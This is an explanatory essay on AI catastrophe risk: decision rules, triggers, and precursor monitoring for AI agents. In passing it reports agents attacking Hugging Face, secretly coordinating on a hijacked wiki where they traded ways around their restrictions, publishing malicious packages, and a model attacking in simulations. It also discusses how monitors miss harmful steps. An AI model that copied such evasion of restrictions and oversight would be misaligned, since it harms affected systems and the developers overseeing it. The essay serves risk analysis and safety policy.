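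The theory fits how people actually choose, and it explains how two reasonable people can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about the safeguard. But someone still has to decide how cautious a government should be on behalf of everyone else, because the formula doesn't determine that.

The answer can also change when the government considers many risks together. If it faced 100 million independent risks like this one and evaluated them all at once, the total number of disasters would be fairly predictable, so the same cautious government should pay only about $106 million per safeguard instead of $200 million. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that, over a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value consistently. This is persuasive for risks that a society can survive many times, such as a website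 failure, but less so for a catastrophe that could end the series of decisions.

### Losses without a limit

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman published what he called a dismal theorem about climate change. It shows that under certain assumptions, the expected benefit of saving one more dollar for the future is infinite. The theorem assumes that extra money becomes ever more valuable as people approach destitution, and that the probability of a disaster falls too slowly with its severity to offset this. The probability can fall this slowly because people have too little data to rule out extreme outcomes.

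For a simplified version, suppose that each time income falls to a tenth of its previous level, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable, and that each further fall is a tenth as likely as the one before.

- Income falls to 1/10: 1 in a million × 100 = 0.0001
- Income falls to 1/100: 1 in 10 million × 10,000 = 0.001
- Income falls to 1/1,000: 1 in 100 million × 1 million = 0.01

Each line is ten times as large as the one before, so the sum has no limit. The least likely outcomes dominate the calculation, and someone who followed it literally would have to give up almost everything today to reduce the risk of them.

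The theorem holds only if income has no lower limit. If income can't fall below a thousandth of today's level, these disasters add about one cent to the value of a dollar saved. If the limit is a millionth, they add about $11. Weitzman recognised that a limit would make the answer finite, but he thought it would still depend heavily on the limit economists chose, and nobody has good evidence about where to set it.

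William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only in special conditions, and that societies do not act as though they would pay any amount to avoid a tiny risk of extinction. Robert Pindyck added that if the value of an extra dollar has a limit, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. These criticisms seem right about the infinite result, but they don't refute Weitzman's more modest point that a cost–benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on assumptions about outcomes no one has observed.

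### Ruin and the worst case

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, argues that risks of ruin need separate treatment. Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, so gains in other years cannot make up for it. A small chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but people who keep taking such chances will eventually be ruined. If 1,000 activities each add a one-in-a-million chance of ruin every year, the combined risk is about one in 1,000 a year, or 9.5% over a century. The paper therefore argues that people who propose an activity that could cause global, irreversible harm should have to show that it is safe.

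The argument gives a good reason to limit the total risk from all activities instead of approving each one separately. It is harder to use as grounds for a ban, because almost any new technology has some imaginable route to ruin, and a regulator that insisted on zero probability would have to forbid them all. Taleb's group tries to avoid this by covering only harms that could spread worldwide, but people disagree about which harms those are. The group included genetically modified crops, for example, which many biologists dispute. Human extinction would qualify, but a $100 trillion loss might not, since people could probably rebuild after losing a year's global output.

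Maximin goes further and ignores probability altogether. The government's worst outcome is a loss of $100 trillion without the safeguard and a cost of $10 million with it. A follower of maximin would therefore buy the safeguard even if the chance of disaster were one in a quadrillion, and would pay almost any price for it.

Under maximin, the safeguard becomes the worse choice if a second kind of disaster, which it does not prevent, could destroy the same $100 trillion. The worst outcome without the safeguard is still a loss of $100 trillion, because nobody can lose the same wealth twice. With the safeguard, the worst outcome is that loss plus the safeguard's $10 million cost. Maximin therefore leads to strange choices when several disasters could cause the same worst outcome, and nobody can be sure that a list of possible disasters is complete.

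The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), calls maximin a terrible idea for most regulation because it usually leaves people worse off. He makes an exception for some cases in which the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators face Knightian uncertainty, meaning they cannot put probabilities on the outcomes. Even then, he sees a difficulty if avoiding the worst outcome would be very expensive or would mean giving up very large benefits. These limits are sensible, but under them maximin would rarely change the decision. Once a regulator has checked that the precaution is inexpensive and the danger is credible, most other rules would lead to the same choice.

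### When the precaution is dangerous

All the rules can mislead people who assume that the precaution itself is safe. Sunstein has long argued that precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid the precaution as well. For example, an emergency stop that reaches every agent in a country's hospitals could disable them all by mistake. If the $10 million safeguard had a one-in-two-million chance of causing a $100 trillion loss itself, that risk would cancel half its expected benefit. If the chance were one in a million, it would cancel the whole benefit, and the government would spend $10 million without reducing the expected loss.

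Precautions can also deny people benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounts to about 8,200 expected deaths among people alive today. Suppose delaying the use of medical agents would remove that risk, but 10,000 patients would die for lack of better treatment. The delay would then cause more expected deaths among people alive today than it prevented. Someone who also counts the people who would never be born after extinction could reach the opposite conclusion, so the dispute may be more about the value of future generations than about AI.

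Sunstein observes that new technologies may also have a small chance of an extraordinary benefit, which he calls a "miracle". Anyone who counts unlikely disasters should count unlikely miracles too, unless they can explain why losses matter more than gains of the same size. For extinction they can, because it is permanent, while people who miss a benefit this decade can often have it in the next.

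### Is an AI disaster improbable?

Critics sometimes compare warnings about AI to Pascal's mugging, because both appeal to huge stakes to justify action. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* moves Bostrom's version of the mugging to a pub and has the mugger rely on plausible claims about humanity's long-term future instead of magic. The comparison works only if the probability of disaster is tiny, and many people who worry about AI do not think it is.

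In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk as much as 20%. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median probability of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction was 5%, and 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot.

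A 10% chance is a quadrillion times higher than the chance Pascal gives the mugger. At that level, the threshold rules and most of the paradoxes no longer matter. A 10% chance of losing $100 trillion is an expected loss of $10 trillion, so every rule in the table would support buying the safeguard.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support the figures given for the risk of extinction from AI. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, adds that a number from an expert sounds like an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. They are right that "10%" implies more precision than anyone has. But the same lack of evidence counts against a confident estimate of one in a million. Someone who cannot say whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% has no reason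 to treat it as negligible.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an online post, argues that precautions are justified if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity might not survive. A reader replied that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many future decades, so the chance that it arrives in this one is very small. That estimate would be a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing about the current state of AI, but it should be raised because AI has repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected.

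In October 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reconsidered the subject in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He writes that he used to worry more about climate change, and that until recently he argued against extinction risk in ways that specialists had answered long ago, such as by saying that an AI system would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He is still "far too uncertain" to argue for a particular position, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly because the stakes are so high. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

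Gowers distinguishes the chance of a disaster from one person's chance of preventing it. If 1,000 mathematicians together lowered the risk by one in 1,000, with equal contributions, each would lower it by one in a million. If they ignored probabilities below one in 100,000, each could dismiss their own contribution, and together they would give up eight million expected lives. Kosonen makes the same point with an asteroid and many defence systems, each of which has a tiny chance of hitting it. If every operator decides that one attempt is not worth making, the asteroid will almost certainly strike the Earth. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting, which people don't usually regard as fanatical even though one vote rarely decides an election.

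Sceptics such as Benthall (2026) dispute the danger itself. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, he breaks risk down into a hazard, the things exposed to it and their vulnerability. He argues that in most extinction stories the direct hazard is an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists, and if it could, people might eventually build one without AI. He therefore finds it odd that warnings of extinction lead to alarm about AI instead of more investment in public health or disarmament.

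This is a good argument for consulting other specialists and for preparing for pandemics whatever their cause, but it does not show that the risk from AI is small. If agents make a dangerous virus much cheaper to design, more people could build one, and they could do it sooner, which would leave less time to prepare.

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the journalist Carl Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did attack, people could fight back with other powerful AI systems on their side. He is more worried about people using AI to hurt one another. The first claim is doubtful because an AI can understand a harm without caring about it. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, often attacked in simulations even though it said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The second claim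 is more plausible, but it assumes that the defending systems don't share the flaw that made the attacker dangerous.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, considers extinction by 2030 a fantasy but accepts that AI is already causing harm and poses many real dangers. The dispute over AI risk is therefore partly about which disaster people mean. Even if extinction within a few years is very unlikely, a large but recoverable disaster caused by agents may not be.

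### Where the rules agree

The choice of rule matters much less when a precaution is cheap and helps in many situations. Suppose a $10 million backup system that agents cannot reach saves $12 million a year by restoring files they delete by mistake. It would also reduce the damage in many less likely scenarios.

By expected value, the everyday savings alone make the system worth buying, and the protection against disasters adds to its value. A government that ignores every risk below one in 100,000 should still buy it, because ordinary deletions are far more likely than that. How the risks are grouped makes no difference, since the system pays for itself even if every disaster falls below the threshold. Even a follower of maximin can agree, because the everyday savings arrive whether or not there is a disaster, and so improve the worst outcome by at least $2 million.

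Daily payment limits and narrower permissions reduce losses from everyday mistakes as well as unforeseen ones. The public health measures that Benthall favours would also help in a natural epidemic. People can adopt any of these measures without first settling the probability of extinction.

The agreement ends when a precaution is expensive and useful only against an unlikely disaster. A long pause in developing new models could cost many billions of dollars and delay medical advances. Two people could both use expected value and still disagree about the pause if one puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at one in a million. When estimates differ this much, better evidence about the probability may do more to settle the dispute than a better decision rule, provided it is safe to wait for that evidence.

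## When should a scenario prompt action, and when is watching enough?

Waiting for better evidence about a disaster is reasonably safe if a warning would probably come first and people could still act on it. Waiting also saves the cost of the precaution if the disaster was never coming. But people who wait may pay more to act late, spend money on a false alarm, or get no warning at all.

### The value of waiting

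Suppose a company has thought of one way its agents could cause a disaster. It can pay for a safeguard now, at a cost of C, or watch for signs of trouble and act only if they appear. On average, watching costs:

w + p·d·C′ + f·C′ + p(1 − d)H

- w is the cost of keeping watch.
- p is the chance of the event, and d is the chance that a usable warning comes before it.
- C′ is the cost of acting late, and f is the chance of a false alarm that makes the company act anyway.
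- H is the harm if the event happens without a usable warning.

Let p = 1%, H = $10 billion, C = $50 million, C′ = $60 million, w = $2 million and f = 5%. The table gives the results in millions of dollars for a good warning system and a poor one.

| | d = 90% | d = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping watch** | 2 | 2 |
| **Late action after a real warning** | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Late action after a false alarm** | 3 | 3 |
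| **Harm without a warning** | 10 | 60 |
| **Total cost of watching** | about 16 | about 65 |
| **Cost of acting now** | 50 | 50 |

The company should watch if d is 90% and act now if it is 40%. The two options cost the same when d is about 55%. Ignoring the scenario would cost $100 million on average, more than either option.

Watching can be cheaper than acting early because the company would pay for late action only about 6% of the time, even though late action costs more.

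The calculation depends most on whether late action works. If d is 90% but late action prevents the harm only half the time, watching costs about $61 million and the company should act now. Watching is better only if late action works at least 62% of the time. The warning must also reach someone with the authority and time to respond, and OpenAI's first sightings of the message board did not reach such a person.

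The case for acting early also depends on how well the safeguard works. If it removed only half the risk, acting now would cost $50 million for the safeguard and leave another $50 million in expected harm. Watching would then be cheaper, even with the poor warning system.

All the figures must cover the same period. If the safeguard lasts ten years but the other figures cover only one year, ten years of watching would cost about $120 million, even allowing for the chance that an alarm ends the watch early. The company should then buy the safeguard at once.

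With the good warning system, acting now becomes cheaper than watching once p rises above about 4%. If p were 0.1% and d were 40%, watching would cost $11 million and ignoring the scenario only $10 million. Some scenarios are therefore not worth watching on their own, although one monitoring system can often cover many of them. The formula uses expected value, so a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would favour acting sooner.

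### Questions to ask about a scenario

People seldom know p or d, but they can often answer simpler questions that bear on them:

- Is there a stated mechanism? If nobody can describe the steps from the agents' actions to the harm, it is hard to estimate p or to know what to watch for.
- Would a precursor appear? If not, d is close to zero.
- Is there time to respond? A warning is useless if the damage is complete before anyone can act.
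- Can people undo the harm? If so, H is smaller, and the event itself can serve as a warning about the next one.
- Does the precaution help elsewhere? Any savings on everyday mistakes reduce the real cost of acting now.

If nobody can explain how a scenario would happen, that is a reason to give it lower priority but not to dismiss it, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have foreseen how its agents would reach Hugging Face.

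| | Agents forming a social network | Trading agents sharing one model | Self-spreading swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Vague for public chatter, clearer for hidden co-ordination | Clear: one signal makes them all sell | Clear for single steps, vague for the whole |
| **Precursor** | Likely, in the messages | Possible, as smaller price swings | Several have already appeared |
| **Time to respond** | Usually enough | Seconds or minutes | Little once it is spreading |
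| **Reversible** | Mostly, apart from leaked data | Often, though some firms may fail | Only in part |
| **Precaution helps elsewhere** | Yes, for narrower permissions | Yes, for automatic pauses | Yes, for better security |

#### Agents forming a social network

Watching is enough for a public site such as Moltbook, where people prompted much of the alarming material and anyone can read the posts. An agent that talks about harming people cannot do much unless someone has given it dangerous permissions.

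A developer that finds its agents communicating when it meant to keep them apart should stop them first and investigate afterwards. After the attack on Hugging Face, such hidden communication counts as a precursor. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems took over a largely dormant German programmers' wiki. They left roughly 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 identities, trading answers and ways around their restrictions. Their internet access was effectively read-only, but the old wiki accepted edits through a type of web request they could still make. Researchers have since found at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents used in this way.

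#### Trading agents sharing one model

The 2010 flash crash is a precedent for many programs reacting to one another's sales. Agents that share a model can also all fail from the same cause, a danger the Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares to the spread of worms through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

If a warning arrives 20 seconds before prices collapse, an automatic trading pause can take effect in time but a committee can't act, so exchanges need to build the pause in advance. They could also ask firms which models their trading agents use, since no firm can tell from its own records how many competitors share its model. Both steps are cheap. Requiring firms to use different models would cost more and might push some of them towards worse ones, so regulators could reasonably wait to see whether agents on the same model trade alike.

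#### A self-spreading swarm

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was imagining agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He believes capabilities are growing much faster because AI now helps build the next generation of AI.

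Many security specialists were unconvinced. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, notes that Amodei gave few details of how agents would do this. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says the internet's many different networks and technologies make a single takeover hard to picture. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, adds that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, while a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. The model's supplier can cut off access, and an attacker who uses an open model still has to pay for computing.

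These are good objections to a takeover of the entire internet, but they are weaker against a smaller disaster. A swarm might also steal computing power, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already using stolen credentials. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. Something like a first attempt may already have happened. Franzen cites a Reuters report that researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public software repository, in May.

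Suppose a scenario has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $300 billion in damage. Even with a 90% chance of a usable warning, the expected harm from it happening without one is $300 million, so any precaution that removed the danger for less than that would be worth buying now. Better isolation of test agents and faster repair of software flaws would not remove the danger completely, but they are easy to justify because they also protect against ordinary hackers.

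Slowing AI development is harder to judge. If this danger would come without warning, a slowdown that cost $10 billion and removed it entirely would be worthwhile as long as the danger's probability was above about 3%. With a 90% chance of a usable warning, the probability would have to be above about 33%. A slowdown could also reduce other risks, which would lower both thresholds.

Amodei's plan begins with a less demanding step. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they can check its safety practices and report incidents, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said his company will do the same. Such access should raise d, because OpenAI's early warnings stayed inside the company.

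### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that moves people from watching a scenario to acting on it. Choosing it early lets them decide while they have time to think. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge during a test run whether the message board was a reason to stop. If the company had already ruled that any contact between isolated agents ends a run, the staff would not have had to make that judgement.

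A useful trigger specifies what someone must observe, what happens next, who is responsible and how soon they must act. It also has to be neither too sensitive nor too lax. In the company's example, each extra percentage point of warning (d) saves about $1 million, while each extra point of false alarms (f) costs $600,000. Making the trigger more sensitive is therefore worthwhile if it adds fewer than about 1.7 points to f for each point it adds to d.

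AI developers use triggers in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these conditional promises "if-then commitments". For example, if a developer finds that a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using biological or chemical weapons, then it will strengthen security, restrict how people can use the model and monitor its use in real time.

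Some commitments also cover what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 must restrict deployment of a model if it cannot reach the required level of protection against misuse, and must pause further development of the model's capabilities if it cannot reach the required level of security. It also promises to set a more advanced threshold whenever a model reaches the existing one.

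Triggers can be social as well as technical. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed tying policies for job losses to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, the policies would include wage insurance and training subsidies, and at about 10%, wider unemployment insurance. An ordinary recession could trigger these measures by mistake. But AI companies don't control the unemployment figures, whereas they usually choose their own capability thresholds and run many of the tests themselves.

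### How triggers fail

A developer that reaches a threshold can move it. Developers are most tempted to do this when a pause would be expensive and competitors are about to release something better, which is when the commitment matters.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Of the changes found, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes (70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings). Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision of its main framework since version 2.2, while xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

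These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another, and an AI system did the first round of coding, which no second person checked independently. Some weakenings may also be sensible corrections to badly drawn thresholds. The study does not establish why developers made the changes, so it is not direct evidence of commercial pressure. But anyone relying on a trigger should allow for the chance that it may no longer be in force when they need it. A trigger that developers honour only half the time would fail the 62% test in the earlier example, however good the warning.

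The law is of limited help. The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to send regulators each update, and California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework with a justification within 30 days. Neither requires the list of every changed commitment that Zhu recommends. Customers and regulators would learn from such a list that a developer had moved a threshold, though the list would not prevent the change.

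Triggers also cover only the dangers someone thought to write down. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) observes that developers' frameworks concentrate on a few tripwires chosen from plausible scenarios with very high potential damage. The paper applies an engineering method that starts from the losses people want to avoid and works back through the control failures that could lead to them. This method can cover more dangers but takes more work, and the paper accepts that it can be right to focus on the worst known hazards first.

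Developers can prepare for some harms they have not foreseen by attaching triggers to their safety assumptions. OpenAI could not have written a trigger for a message board it had not imagined, but it had assumed that its test agents could not reach the internet. A rule that stopped all similar tests whenever a safety assumption failed would have applied in late May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The rule would not cover harms that arise without any assumption failing, such as a bidding war between buying agents that are all following their instructions.

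### Precaution or resilience?

In "Algorithmic Black Swans", Kolt argues for acting before large-scale harm occurs. Prevention can be much cheaper than repair, some losses cannot be compensated, and early action can keep other choices open. He draws on a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the formula, d may improve as people wait, but C′ also rises.

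Kolt rejects the strict precautionary principle for much the same reasons as Sunstein. His proposals include trying many different regulatory strategies at once, testing them by experiment, and giving more weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. For instance, regulators could pay people who find weaknesses in dangerous AI systems, then plant some weaknesses to see whether anyone finds them.

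In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit damage and recover from it. They start from much the same uncertainty as Kolt but reach a different conclusion. Like the critics of extinction estimates, they think the probabilities people give for AI risks have no sound basis. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject, so it should choose policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if those beliefs are wrong. Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that institutions will have to respond quickly to effects nobody could foresee. Resilience has an advantage over triggers here, since a tested backup works even against failures nobody predicted.

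Both sides want better information about how AI is failing in use, and several competing regulators instead of a single powerful one. They disagree mainly about whether to restrict powerful models before anyone has demonstrated the harm.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that such restrictions gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up. Governments would then need ever stricter controls, and the whole defence would depend on a single barrier. They point to cybersecurity, where automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools were freely available to both attackers and defenders, and defenders used them to repair their software.

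That history is encouraging, but the essay says the early years were rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites. It also says that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that governments have a weak record of investing in resilience. A few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it well. Resilience to loss of control is still largely an aspiration. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has little more than a general aim of being able to detect and shut down AI systems that go wrong.

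Some resilience policies are also hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging the open release of models, while staying ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes the spread of risks from such models as irreversible. It made resilience one of its four main research areas because prevention alone was proving insufficient, but kept prevention alongside it.

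Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but to spend freely on expertise, information and legal powers, so that they can act competently if the need becomes clear. As an example of regulating too early, they cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

The formula gives a rough idea of what such preparation is worth. If the preparation raised d from 40% to 90% in the company's example, the cost of the best option would fall from $50 million to about $16 million, so the preparation would be worth up to $34 million. But Winter and Bullock say this capacity takes years to build, and Amodei's warning was about the next 6 to 12 months. If he is right about the swarm, governments that start preparing now will not be ready in time and will need some other precaution in the meantime.

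The case for early restrictions would be stronger if:

- serious failures turned out to come without smaller ones first, or if developers kept finding precursors only months later, as Anthropic did with its January break-in;
- agents' attacks spread faster than defenders could contain them. If the number of hijacked computers doubles every hour, a ten-hour delay makes the problem about 1,000 times larger;
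- developers had a clear use for the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

The case for resilience would be stronger if defenders were repairing flaws faster than agents could exploit them, if most incidents remained small and recoverable, and if restrictions mainly held back law-abiding users. It would also help to know how quickly freely available models catch up with the best closed ones, a gap the Singapore Consensus puts at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A hospital might be able to replace its most vulnerable systems in 12 months, but probably not in 3.

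## What should be monitored, and what will monitoring miss?

Watching a scenario instead of acting on it is reasonable only if someone will probably notice the warning signs. The most useful signs are precursors, because they are much more common than the disasters that follow some of them. Nuclear and aviation authorities have recorded precursors for about half a century. AI companies can already detect many agent failures as they happen, but much of what they learn stays inside the company. The first US reporting laws cover few incidents that fall short of serious harm.

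### Why precursors are worth counting

Suppose agents cause a certain kind of disaster once in 100 years on average, and one in 100 precursors turns into that disaster. Then there will be about one precursor a year. There is a 90% chance that no disaster will happen in the first ten years. By the rule of three, ten years without a disaster is also compatible with a disaster every three or four years.

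Someone who has counted ten precursors over the same ten years knows much more, because that count suggests a true rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 a year. If one precursor in 100 leads to disaster, a disaster should occur about once every 50 to 200 years.

The "one in 100" figure is the weak point, because we can learn little about the risk from a count of precursors unless someone can estimate how close each one came to disaster.

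### How nuclear analysts measure a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the program's main aim has always been to measure the combined risk from all US plants. The figures below come from Hunter's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

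1. Plant operators report events and equipment failures. There were 165 reports in 2024.
2. Analysts discard reports of low concern. They discarded 141 and kept 24.
3. They enter the failures that occurred into a model of how accidents unfold, and calculate the chance that further failures would have damaged the reactor core.
4. They call the event a precursor if that chance exceeds a threshold, usually one in a million. Nine of the 24 did.

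The NRC counted a tenth precursor that an inspection had found and no operator had reported. Even a mature reporting system can therefore miss a serious problem.

Eight of the ten precursors were faults that left a plant with less protection than it should have had for between 92 days and a year. The duration matters because a broken backup generator is dangerous only if the plant needs it before someone repairs it. At the Watts Bar plant, an operator closed the wrong valve while the matching equipment was out for maintenance, then reopened it four minutes later. Analysts judged the risk too low for the event to count as a precursor.

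Near misses become rarer as they become more serious. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the totals for 1969 to 2005:

| Chance of core damage | Events |
|---|---|
| **All events examined** | 63,005 |
| **Above 1 in 1 million** | 262 |
| **Above 1 in 10,000** | 166 |
| **Above 1 in 1,000** | 26 |
| **Above 1 in 10** | 3 |

### How aviation persuades people to report

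In October 1974, a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514. United shared the lesson only with its own staff, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. In December, the TWA plane hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting program in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union explained that the reports could not go to the regulator. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting them in 1976.

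Pilots who report a mistake to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA then removes the names, returns the identifying part of the form to the sender and destroys the originals.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It cannot order anyone to fix a problem. Voluntary reports cannot show how often a problem occurs, but they do explain how mistakes happen, often in the words of the person who made them.

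### What the same methods would require for agents

An analyst could measure how close an agent came to disaster much as the NRC does. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database and a permission check stops it. If the check fails once in 50 attempts, and restoring the backup fails once in 20, the attempt had a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the data for good. Thirty such attempts a year would mean 0.03 expected disasters a year, or about one every 33 years.

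This calculation is less reliable for agents than for reactors. An agent that fails one permission check may try a different route, which a jammed valve cannot do, so the chance that the next safeguard fails is not fixed. A developer may also replace the model before anyone has enough data to estimate these chances.

Companies would also need shared definitions. If one company counts every blocked deletion as a near miss and another counts only those that reach a live system, their totals can't be compared. Companies should also count weakened safeguards, as the NRC does. For example, Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity exercises were dangerous as soon as they had internet access, before any agent misused it.

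Analysts also need exposure figures to turn counts into rates. Offshore energy provides a model. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Precursor Safety Data Publications* include estimates of how many well-control equipment components are in use, and analysts can compare these estimates with the number of failures.

Protecting people who report may be the hardest part to copy from aviation. Pilots usually report their own mistakes, but an AI company's employee may be exposing their employer's decision. Anonymity is also harder to preserve when there are only a few leading developers. Anyone who read an anonymous report that 700 agents had attacked a company that hosts AI models would know which incident it described.

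### Watching agents while they work

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that monitor an agent's behaviour in real time, flag anything unusual, and either stop the agent or alert a person. The report recommends closer monitoring when the stakes are high, when an action is hard to reverse, and when the agent's design gives it more freedom, for example to choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. It also recommends layered checks before an action, during it, and across a series of steps.

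Monitoring can cost as much as running the agents, and a poorly tuned monitor can overwhelm the people who respond to its alerts. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are seriously harmful and irreversible. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

- Real alarms: 9
- False alarms: about 1,000

Only one alarm in about 112 is real. At five minutes each, staff would need 84 hours a day to check them all.

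Suppose the company uses this monitor only for irreversible actions, which made up 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The monitor would then check 8,000 actions a day and produce nine real alarms and only eight false ones. This is a good reason to concentrate on actions that are hard to undo. But the company would miss harmless-looking steps that prepare for a harmful one, such as leaving a note for another agent, so it still needs a cheaper check on all other actions.

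Monitoring whole groups of agents is less developed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists monitoring many deployed agents, to detect and stop co-ordinated misuse, as a research priority. It also says that practices for multi-agent systems are still being actively researched. An outside review in October 2026 found gaps even in one leading developer's monitoring of its own agents.

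### What developers have to report

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather cases largely from news coverage. They show what kinds of harm have occurred, but they miss incidents that nobody made public, and they don't record how much the systems were used, which is needed to calculate a rate. Reporting laws could fill some of these gaps.

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

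- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
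- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring it out does not count.

Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The office's reporting portal is already open to developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised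 summary every year.

A state official told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The official's office added that the legislature had not intended the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. At the same hearing, the committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

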